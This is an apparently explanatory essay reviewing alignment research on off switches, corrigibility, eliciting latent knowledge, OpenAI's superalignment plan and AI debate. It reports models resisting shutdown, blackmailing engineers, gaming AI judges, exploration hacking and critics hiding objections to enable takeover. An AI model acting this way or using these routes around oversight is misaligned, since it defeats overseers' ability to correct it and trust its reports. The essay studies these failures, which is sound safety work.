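A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. To avoid this, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed giving the machine the goal of doing what a person wants, but leaving it unsure what that is.

In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0.

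- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it waits, a rational person allows the action only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. In general, if U is the value of the action, waiting beats the next best option by

min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

where E is an expected value and P a probability. In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

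Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the objection that people make mistakes. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for instance, should not let the toddler switch it off. If the person in the robot example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot still waits if e is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good waits only if e is below 5%. The researchers also conceded that a robot can be too unsure of what people want to be useful.

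The paper's conclusion left two problems for later work, and both turned out to be serious. The robot's model of what people want could be wrong, and the robot might have other ways to find out what they want.

Ten months later, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) used an example to show what can happen when a machine's model is wrong. (CIRL is the framework of cooperative games on which the off-switch game is based.) The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value the risky action has. In one machine in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54.

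The faulty machine is uncertain about what the person wants, as the proposal requires, but it rates the risky action best either way, so it ignores the person's advice, including an instruction to shut down. In 5% of games, the machine is faulty and the risky action is the bad one. The person loses 2.5 from these cases, averaged over all games. They can never gain more than 2 in a game, so they lose overall whatever they do.

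Carey then tried several repairs:

- Programmers can force the machine to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works, the faulty version will do so.
- They can give the machine a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when nothing is wrong, so it is worth nothing.
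- They can give it the same reward for shutting down as it expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button costs the machine a little, and fails if avoiding the button gains it a little.

Carey, whose research Yudkowsky's organization had supported, wanted a shutdown module that was small enough for engineers to verify and would work even if the rest of the system was full of errors. The laboratory's halting program is closer to that module than to the off-switch game, because it doesn't rely on the system's values. But the first repair shows that a system with bad values may still look for a way around the program.

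*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether disobedience in a machine is always a fault. Some researchers denied that it is, because a machine with an accurate model of what a person wants can sometimes serve them better by ignoring a mistaken order. Carey replies that a shutdown button is for cases where the machine is wrong about what the person wants.

### What happens when the machine has learned enough

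The other problem in the 2016 conclusion became known as fully updated deference. An undated page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, explains that instead of letting people switch it off, a machine unsure of their wishes may do better to avoid shutdown, learn everything it can from watching them, and then act on what it has learned.

In the example above, waiting is worth 5.5 to the robot if the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If the robot can instead disable the switch, learn the action's true value by studying the person, and then decide for itself, it gets the full 6, so it could prefer to do that.

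Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) printed an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Russell replied that "do nothing and keep observing" is also an action, so the robot would ask permission for it unless it was certain to be harmless. He also thought the critics had made an absurd assumption, that the machine would start out giving zero probability to what people really want. He argued that if the machine ended up only 0.1% wrong, people would still get 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

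Yudkowsky answered that the machine can stop deferring before it is certain, once it expects that no further evidence will be worth collecting. It can predict when that will happen and protect itself in advance. He also expected any learning rule people know how to write to end up far from human values.

The blog's author concluded that the two disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Carey's sign error is a simple example of such a model. An official who expects designers to avoid such errors should find Russell's replies convincing, but would also have less need for an off switch.

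### A flaw that took eight years

A further problem came from Russell's own research center. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a well-meaning AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by not letting that person decide whether to switch it off.

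In their example, an AI has obtained a program to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the program is the old type or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| System 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| System 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, a person with system 1.0 refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A person with system 2.0 agrees. The average result is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one.

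Giving the person more information may not fix this, because Garber and colleagues prove that it can make the AI defer less. They also show that the AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, but people are unlikely to know everything a superhuman system knows.

Here the AI serves the person better by not asking. Together with Carey's result, this creates a danger, because if well-designed machines sometimes skip the off switch for good reasons, people can't treat skipping it as a sign that a machine is faulty.

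Nobody has refuted the original theorem, but researchers now understand much better what it requires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that the machine must have well-calibrated uncertainty and treat people's decisions as good evidence about its goal. The machine can't infer both what people want and how rational they are from their behavior alone. Someone who switches off a robot may dislike what it is doing or may be making a mistake, so designers have to build in assumptions about which is more likely.

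### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, instead used objections as a research method. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used them to look for a way to make an AI system report what it knows.

The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating the doors and other machinery. People watch through a camera and train the AI to choose plans that leave the diamond appearing to be in place. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might be able to predict this, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong. They need the AI to answer honestly when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

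Christiano and colleagues alternate between two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the AI to answer honestly, and a breaker describes a plausible situation in which that training would fail. The breaker needs only one such situation and doesn't have to show that it is likely. The builder then has to change the proposal or start again.

The builder might begin by training the AI on questions that people can answer themselves, and rewarding correct answers. The breaker replies that the AI could learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. Those answers would all be correct in training, but the AI would later say that the diamond was safe when the camera showed only a picture of it.

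Next, the builder could reward the AI for using the simplest method that gets the answers right. The AI already knows where the diamond is, so reporting what it knows should be simpler than working out what a person would think. The breaker replies that a very advanced AI may represent the world in concepts unlike ours, and translating them into human terms could then be more complicated than imitating a person.

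In this case, ARC published the most damaging objection along with its proposal. It then held a contest for better strategies in early 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes for promising ideas, but none of them solved the problem.

More than four years after the report, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the breaker's first objection into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behavior is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. If people's judgments are all correct during training, an honest AI and one that says what people would believe give exactly the same answers, so feedback can't favor one over the other. The two AIs' answers differ only later, when people are fooled.

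The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee success, not that it will usually fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI to find out what it believes. The problem is still unsolved, but researchers know more about what a solution would require.

This matters for the laboratory's plan, which rewards the new system for work that the overseer approves. Training therefore can't distinguish a system that does good work from one that does work the overseer will like. The reply to objection 6, a later comparison with real results, helps only where people can eventually see those results.

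### Leike's reasons for optimism

In December 2022, Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended the company's approach in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. OpenAI planned to train AI systems with human feedback, use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, and eventually have AI do alignment research.

One objection to the plan is that the AI doing the research would already have to be aligned. Leike replied that the plan aims only for a system about as good at alignment research as people are. Another objection is that people could not judge the AI's research. Leike replied that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and later told 80,000 Hours that this holds for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

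Published criticisms don't always come from a long search for flaws. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* appeared soon after the essay, when Yudkowsky and Soares had encouraged people to write up their views. It took about a week and was its author's first written assessment of an alignment plan.

In July 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for the plan. Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that a new team would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Leike and its other leader left. The first serious setback was organizational, and replies to technical objections could not have prevented it. The official should ask what would happen to the laboratory's safeguards if the people who run them resigned.

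The technical idea has done better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, proposed ways to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, and tested them by training a model. The best AI methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best AI methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results.

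This is good evidence for Leike's claim that AI can do useful alignment research. It is much weaker evidence that people can evaluate that research, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Critics of Leike's plan were worried about the hard-to-supervise tasks, where a person has to decide whether the AI's argument is right.

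The results also make it harder to say what it means for a system to be "about as good" as human researchers. AI already beats experienced people on work that a benchmark can score, but nobody can reliably score the rest. A laboratory could therefore fail to notice that its system's research had passed the point where people can check it, because the measurable part would still be going well.

### Training that carried over, and training that didn't

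People used to argue in the abstract about whether good behavior that an AI learns in one setting will carry over to others. Researchers can now test this on real models, at least up to the models' current abilities.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of misbehavior that, according to Leike, Anthropic had nearly eliminated. In tests using fictional scenarios, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

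| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

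The last row is the most encouraging. Those conversations are quite unlike the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model still learned to behave well when it faced a temptation itself, and it did better on a broader audit than models trained on close copies of the tests.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about that statement reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later training with rewards.

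Kutasov and colleagues also report that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Training a model on scenarios like its tests can therefore remove the warning sign without removing most of the problem, which is also how the heart-rhythm drugs misled doctors.

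Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic gave a less hopeful summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder for people to see why the model did something.

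These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training carried over badly. Together, the findings suggest that good behavior can spread to new situations but that developers can't assume it has.

Each side of the older debate can claim some support. Christiano argued in 2022 that developers would be able to study real failures in weak systems and learn from them. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they found a failure, tested three explanations for it, and traced it mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Lindsey's summary fits Yudkowsky's warning that good conduct in the settings developers can test may not last outside them. However, Lindsey compares how today's models behave in different contexts, while Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a system strong enough to defeat humans.

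The laboratory's reply to objection 12 depends on the system having a settled character. In 2022, people could only argue about whether training can produce one. The official can now ask how the laboratory trained the system and how it behaved in situations unlike its training. Good results would make the reply more believable, but they would still come from a system that had little to gain by misbehaving. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

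### How much three proposals can show

None of the three proposals has yet delivered a way to align superhuman AI, but this is weak evidence of how often alignment proposals are sound. Even if 63% of all proposals succeeded, three chosen at random would all fail about 5% of the time. These three are also not a random sample, because well-known proposals attract more critics. Leike's plan is unfinished, so it may be too early to call it a failure.

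The proposers themselves had named most of the serious objections described here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned wrong models and other sources of information in their last paragraph, Christiano and colleagues published the objection about imitating people's beliefs, and Leike addressed the difficulty of evaluating research. Only the problem of an AI that knows more than the person took years to emerge, though the 2016 paper had already listed uncertainty about the robot's plans as a complication for future work.

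That would suggest high coverage, but only of flaws found so far. The off-switch case also shows little sign of wrongful dismissal, since its inventors never said they had solved the two problems they left open. A reader who remembered the theorem but forgot the last paragraph could still have become too confident.

Optimists can fairly point out that these discoveries took little effort and did no harm. Carey used a few small games to show that a sign error could defeat the off switch, without anyone building a dangerous machine. NASA, by contrast, learned about the Mars Observer's leaking valve only by losing the probe.

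Objections have also led to better proposals. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey co-wrote, proves that a machine of the off-switch type will shut down safely under four conditions, including that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' harder game and gives a small set of goals that guarantee a machine will accept correction in the adapted game.

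These guarantees apply to the games, and someone still has to show that a real AI system meets their conditions. But a designer who reads these papers knows to avoid several specific mistakes that nobody had identified in 2016. If designers learn from earlier proposals in this way, later ones should be more likely to be sound, and a prior based on the oldest proposals would be too low.

The laboratory's document answers twelve objections and, unlike all this work, leaves no problem open. This should worry the official, who should ask each of the laboratory's researchers in private what they would have written in a final paragraph on future work.

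## Objections and replies written by AI systems

AI systems now do much of the research in leading laboratories, so an AI may have written the laboratory's plan, the twelve objections and the twelve replies. The official could then have less reason to believe them, even if every word were the same. People who propose a plan usually want it to work, so most of their mistakes are honest. But if developers rewarded an AI for plans that reviewers accepted, it may have learned to write acceptable plans whether or not they work.

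### Texts chosen for looking convincing

Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) argued for having AI do alignment research. A commenter objected that rewarding an AI for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Consider every possible text of 10,000 bits, which is about 200 words. Perhaps 2^200 of these texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of them would be correct. If an AI picks at random from the promising ones, the chance that its choice is correct is

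2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100

or about one in 10^30. Stricter reviewing helps, but not enough. The commenter guessed that 2^150 texts would still look right to an expert who studied each for five years, and only about one in 10^15 of those would be correct. On this view, acceptance means little unless the author is also aiming at the truth. Researchers who try to be right consider only a tiny part of the promising texts, and much of that part may be correct.

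Christiano replied that nearly everything a person could write that looks like good alignment work is also wrong, yet people sometimes produce good work. One can't infer from the number of bad texts how an author chooses what to write. Christiano thought it more useful to imagine delegating the research to a sociopath, who is capable but doesn't care whether the work is right. Fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing the work if the evaluation is short. But Christiano expects good work to rapidly become the easier option when the evaluation is long and critics who know as much as the author point out flaws, though this depends on the kind of work.

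Researchers have observed the problem with short evaluations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding the rewards. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. As training went on, the judge accepted more of the model's solutions, but fewer of them were correct.

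The official can allow for this in the prior. Suppose a quarter of the AI's plans are sound when it tries to be right, and the better examination described earlier passes just under 10% of the unsound ones. A plan that passes then has a 77% chance of being sound. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI was trying only to persuade, in which case its plan is unsound and always passes. The chance that a plan that passes is sound falls to 44%. An examination that caught every honest mistake would raise this only to 50%.

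### Whether judging a proposal is easier than making one

Leike's plan depends on people being able to recognize good alignment research that they could not have produced. Christiano pointed to mathematics, physics and computer science, where recognizing a good idea is much easier than having it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with some kinds of work much easier to judge than others.

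A critic answered that judging is easy in those fields because they define precisely what they study, and alignment doesn't. Christiano replied that a good definition is easier to recognize than to invent, and that "recognition is not trivial" is a much weaker claim than "recognition is as hard as generation".

They also disagreed about cryptography, where the critics' example was the cipher AES. To judge a cipher, researchers first had to discover which attacks it must withstand, and one commenter guessed that this took about ten times as much effort as then designing AES. Christiano still thought it clear that recognizing good ciphers, and good attacks on them, is easier than inventing them, even though people often make mistakes.

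Leike conceded part of the objection, that people without AI help probably could not reject every bad proposal. Rejecting the bad ones matters most, since an AI can always write more proposals if people reject some good ones. Leike was more optimistic about people who have AI help in finding flaws.

The critics' point about AES applies well to objection 12, that the system behaves well until it can seize control. If the laboratory could reliably test whether good conduct was a settled part of the system's character, it could retrain the system until the system passed. Learning to judge the reply to this objection would therefore be a large part of solving the problem. For objection 2, about staff who agree with the overseer too readily, judging the reply is clearly easier, because the official can read the results of a simple experiment.

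### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested helping judges by having a second AI attack what the first one proposes. In their scheme, called debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company has installed a different version of the library. The judge only has to check the version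 number and doesn't need to understand the whole program.

A debate like this follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare it to a game of Go, which explores very few of the possible moves but is still evidence about who plays better. Good debaters avoid any claim that their opponent could later refute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time could in principle settle questions whose full argument would be far too long to read.

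The laboratory's table gives only one reply to each objection. In a debate, the critic could have asked what makes a system's character "settled" and then challenged the answer.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe trials of debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and used ambiguous words, and rule changes dealt with these tactics. For example, a debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had been said since. No rule change solved what they call the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

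Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof behind the quick test must contain a mistake somewhere.

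A judge might see through this example, because the two arguments look so different. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build less obvious examples for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly has a flaw, even though no single claim looks suspicious.

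Checking a sample of an argument's steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 50 at random will find the false one only 5% of the time. Honest arguments can be just as long and depend just as much on every step, so a judge who rejects long arguments will also reject true ones.

This kind of flaw makes it hard to distinguish coverage from wrongful dismissal. A critic may correctly say that the laboratory's argument must contain an error. If the judges then demand the exact step where the argument fails, they will dismiss a fatal objection because that step is too hard to find. NASA's managers made a similar demand when they asked engineers to prove that Challenger was unsafe.

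### Letting the critic be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate between two AIs. One, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, acts as the critic, but it only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, not find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and states whether the probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one a person can judge. The prover earns rewards for correctly identifying the estimator's errors.

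The prover gains little from a flaw that it cannot find itself. Suppose it offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover's reward is small. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

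The protocol accepts correct arguments only under two assumptions. The prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim it uses, and the argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If the chance of error on each part is at most ε, then

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

and a stable argument is one with a small ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, so a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the claim. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion worthless. The laboratory's plan needs all twelve replies, so a 5% doubt about each could leave a doubt of up to 60%.

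If either assumption fails, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but correct ones may lose too. The protocol therefore protects against obfuscation partly by letting some true claims lose. The guarantee also applies only to average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong on a particular question. The proof that a good enough estimator exists uses the true answers to construct one, but training would have to find one without them.

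The main theorem itself was wrong in an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and fixed it. They had a written proof to check, as Victor Shoup did with OAEP.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues worked out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works in a data center with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do a week or two of human work and send back a paper, after which staff reset everything. The safety case makes four main claims:

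- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
- Continued training during use keeps its error rate low.
- A few errors can't cause a disaster in this setting.

The claim about playing well has the largest gap. A system could avoid trying certain arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, it might leave out good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how to rule it out.

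The claim about correct answers also needs judges without large systematic biases, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts. They also could not say how to support the stability assumption, so they left its evidence box blank. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice.

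The last claim limits the argument to settings where a disaster would take many bad actions. If the system takes 2,000 actions in a run and at most one in 1,000 is bad, the developer should expect at most about two bad actions, and has to show that sabotage would take many more. Buhl and colleagues grant that this probably won't work for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and under objection 12, one well-chosen action might be enough to cause a disaster.

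They concluded in May 2025 that the argument was "not strong with current techniques". Since then, the proof for the debate protocol they planned to use has been corrected, and Kenton and colleagues have shown that training by debate can work on mathematics problems. Neither result rules out exploration hacking.

### Whether debate helps judges find the truth

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a passage. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But in another 2024 study, judges who could see everything the debaters saw often did about as well without a debate.

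According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse with a single AI adviser than with a debate when the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In the study with human advisers, the adviser caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. If one AI wrote both the objections and the replies, the laboratory's table is closer to a single adviser than to a debate.

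*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic, which kept starting accuracy low.

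| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they were still wrong 42% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If they were equally accurate about true and false claims, their verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which would raise a prior of 10% to 13%. The weighted vote would raise it to 17%. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but in most settings AI judges did not improve comparably to people.

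Carro and colleagues also found that discussion could favor the wrong answer. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected theirs. In diverse panels the pattern reversed, so the official should choose judges with different backgrounds.

Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. These tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect could be from about 3 to 14 points.

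Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Tricks that weren't screened this way might have less effect, but a laboratory could easily screen its replies in the same way. Tricks might also cancel out if both sides in a debate used them, but only the laboratory writes the replies in its table.

### When one good criticism is enough

A critic can help an AI judge in some conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tried, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, with little change in how often it rejected right ones.

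In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the official can test beforehand whether the critics outperform the judges on problems with known answers and whether the judges verify what critics tell them.

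Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so hearing the solver defend its answer did not help the judge. This is a problem for the laboratory, whose document consists mostly of such defenses. The result may not hold everywhere, because Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of rebuttal helped when they trained with a weaker judge.

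Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic along with the solver. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed almost half of the accuracy gap caused by not having those answers.

At first, however, the critic learned to win on almost every problem by writing at length, whether the solution was right or wrong. A judge who rejects almost everything tells the official as little as one who accepts almost everything. The critic stopped winning so often when Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words, but that limit may leave no room for a subtle objection. They think critics trained this way will probably manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

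### More coverage and more wrongful dismissal

The best AI reviewers already catch most planted errors in some fields, so AI critics can raise coverage. But AI authors can also raise the rate of wrongful dismissal, because they can write many replies and keep the most persuasive. Suppose each reply to a fatal objection has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly accepted by the judges. If an AI writes 20 replies, there is a 64% chance that the judges would accept at least one. The laboratory could use a model of the judges to find that reply and show them only that one.

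The table applies the earlier formula, with a prior of 10%.

| Critics and author | Coverage | Wrongful dismissal | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human critics, human author | 70% | 5% | 3.0 | 25% |
| AI critics, human author | 95% | 5% | 10.3 | 53% |
| AI critics, persuasive AI author | 95% | 30% | 3.0 | 25% |
| AI critics, best of 20 AI replies | 95% | 64% | 1.5 | 14% |

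As these illustrative rates show, a more persuasive author can cancel everything the official gained from better critics. The official should therefore ask how many drafts the AI wrote, how the laboratory chose among them, and whether anyone trained the AI on the reactions of these or similar judges.

The 95% coverage figure may also be too high for the objections that matter most. If the critic is a copy of the system under review, and that system is waiting until it can seize control, the critic has a strong reason to leave out any objection that would expose the system. It has no such reason to hide a planted error in a paper about astrophysics, so its score on planted errors would not reveal the problem. The laboratory therefore also needs critics that don't share the system's training, including people.
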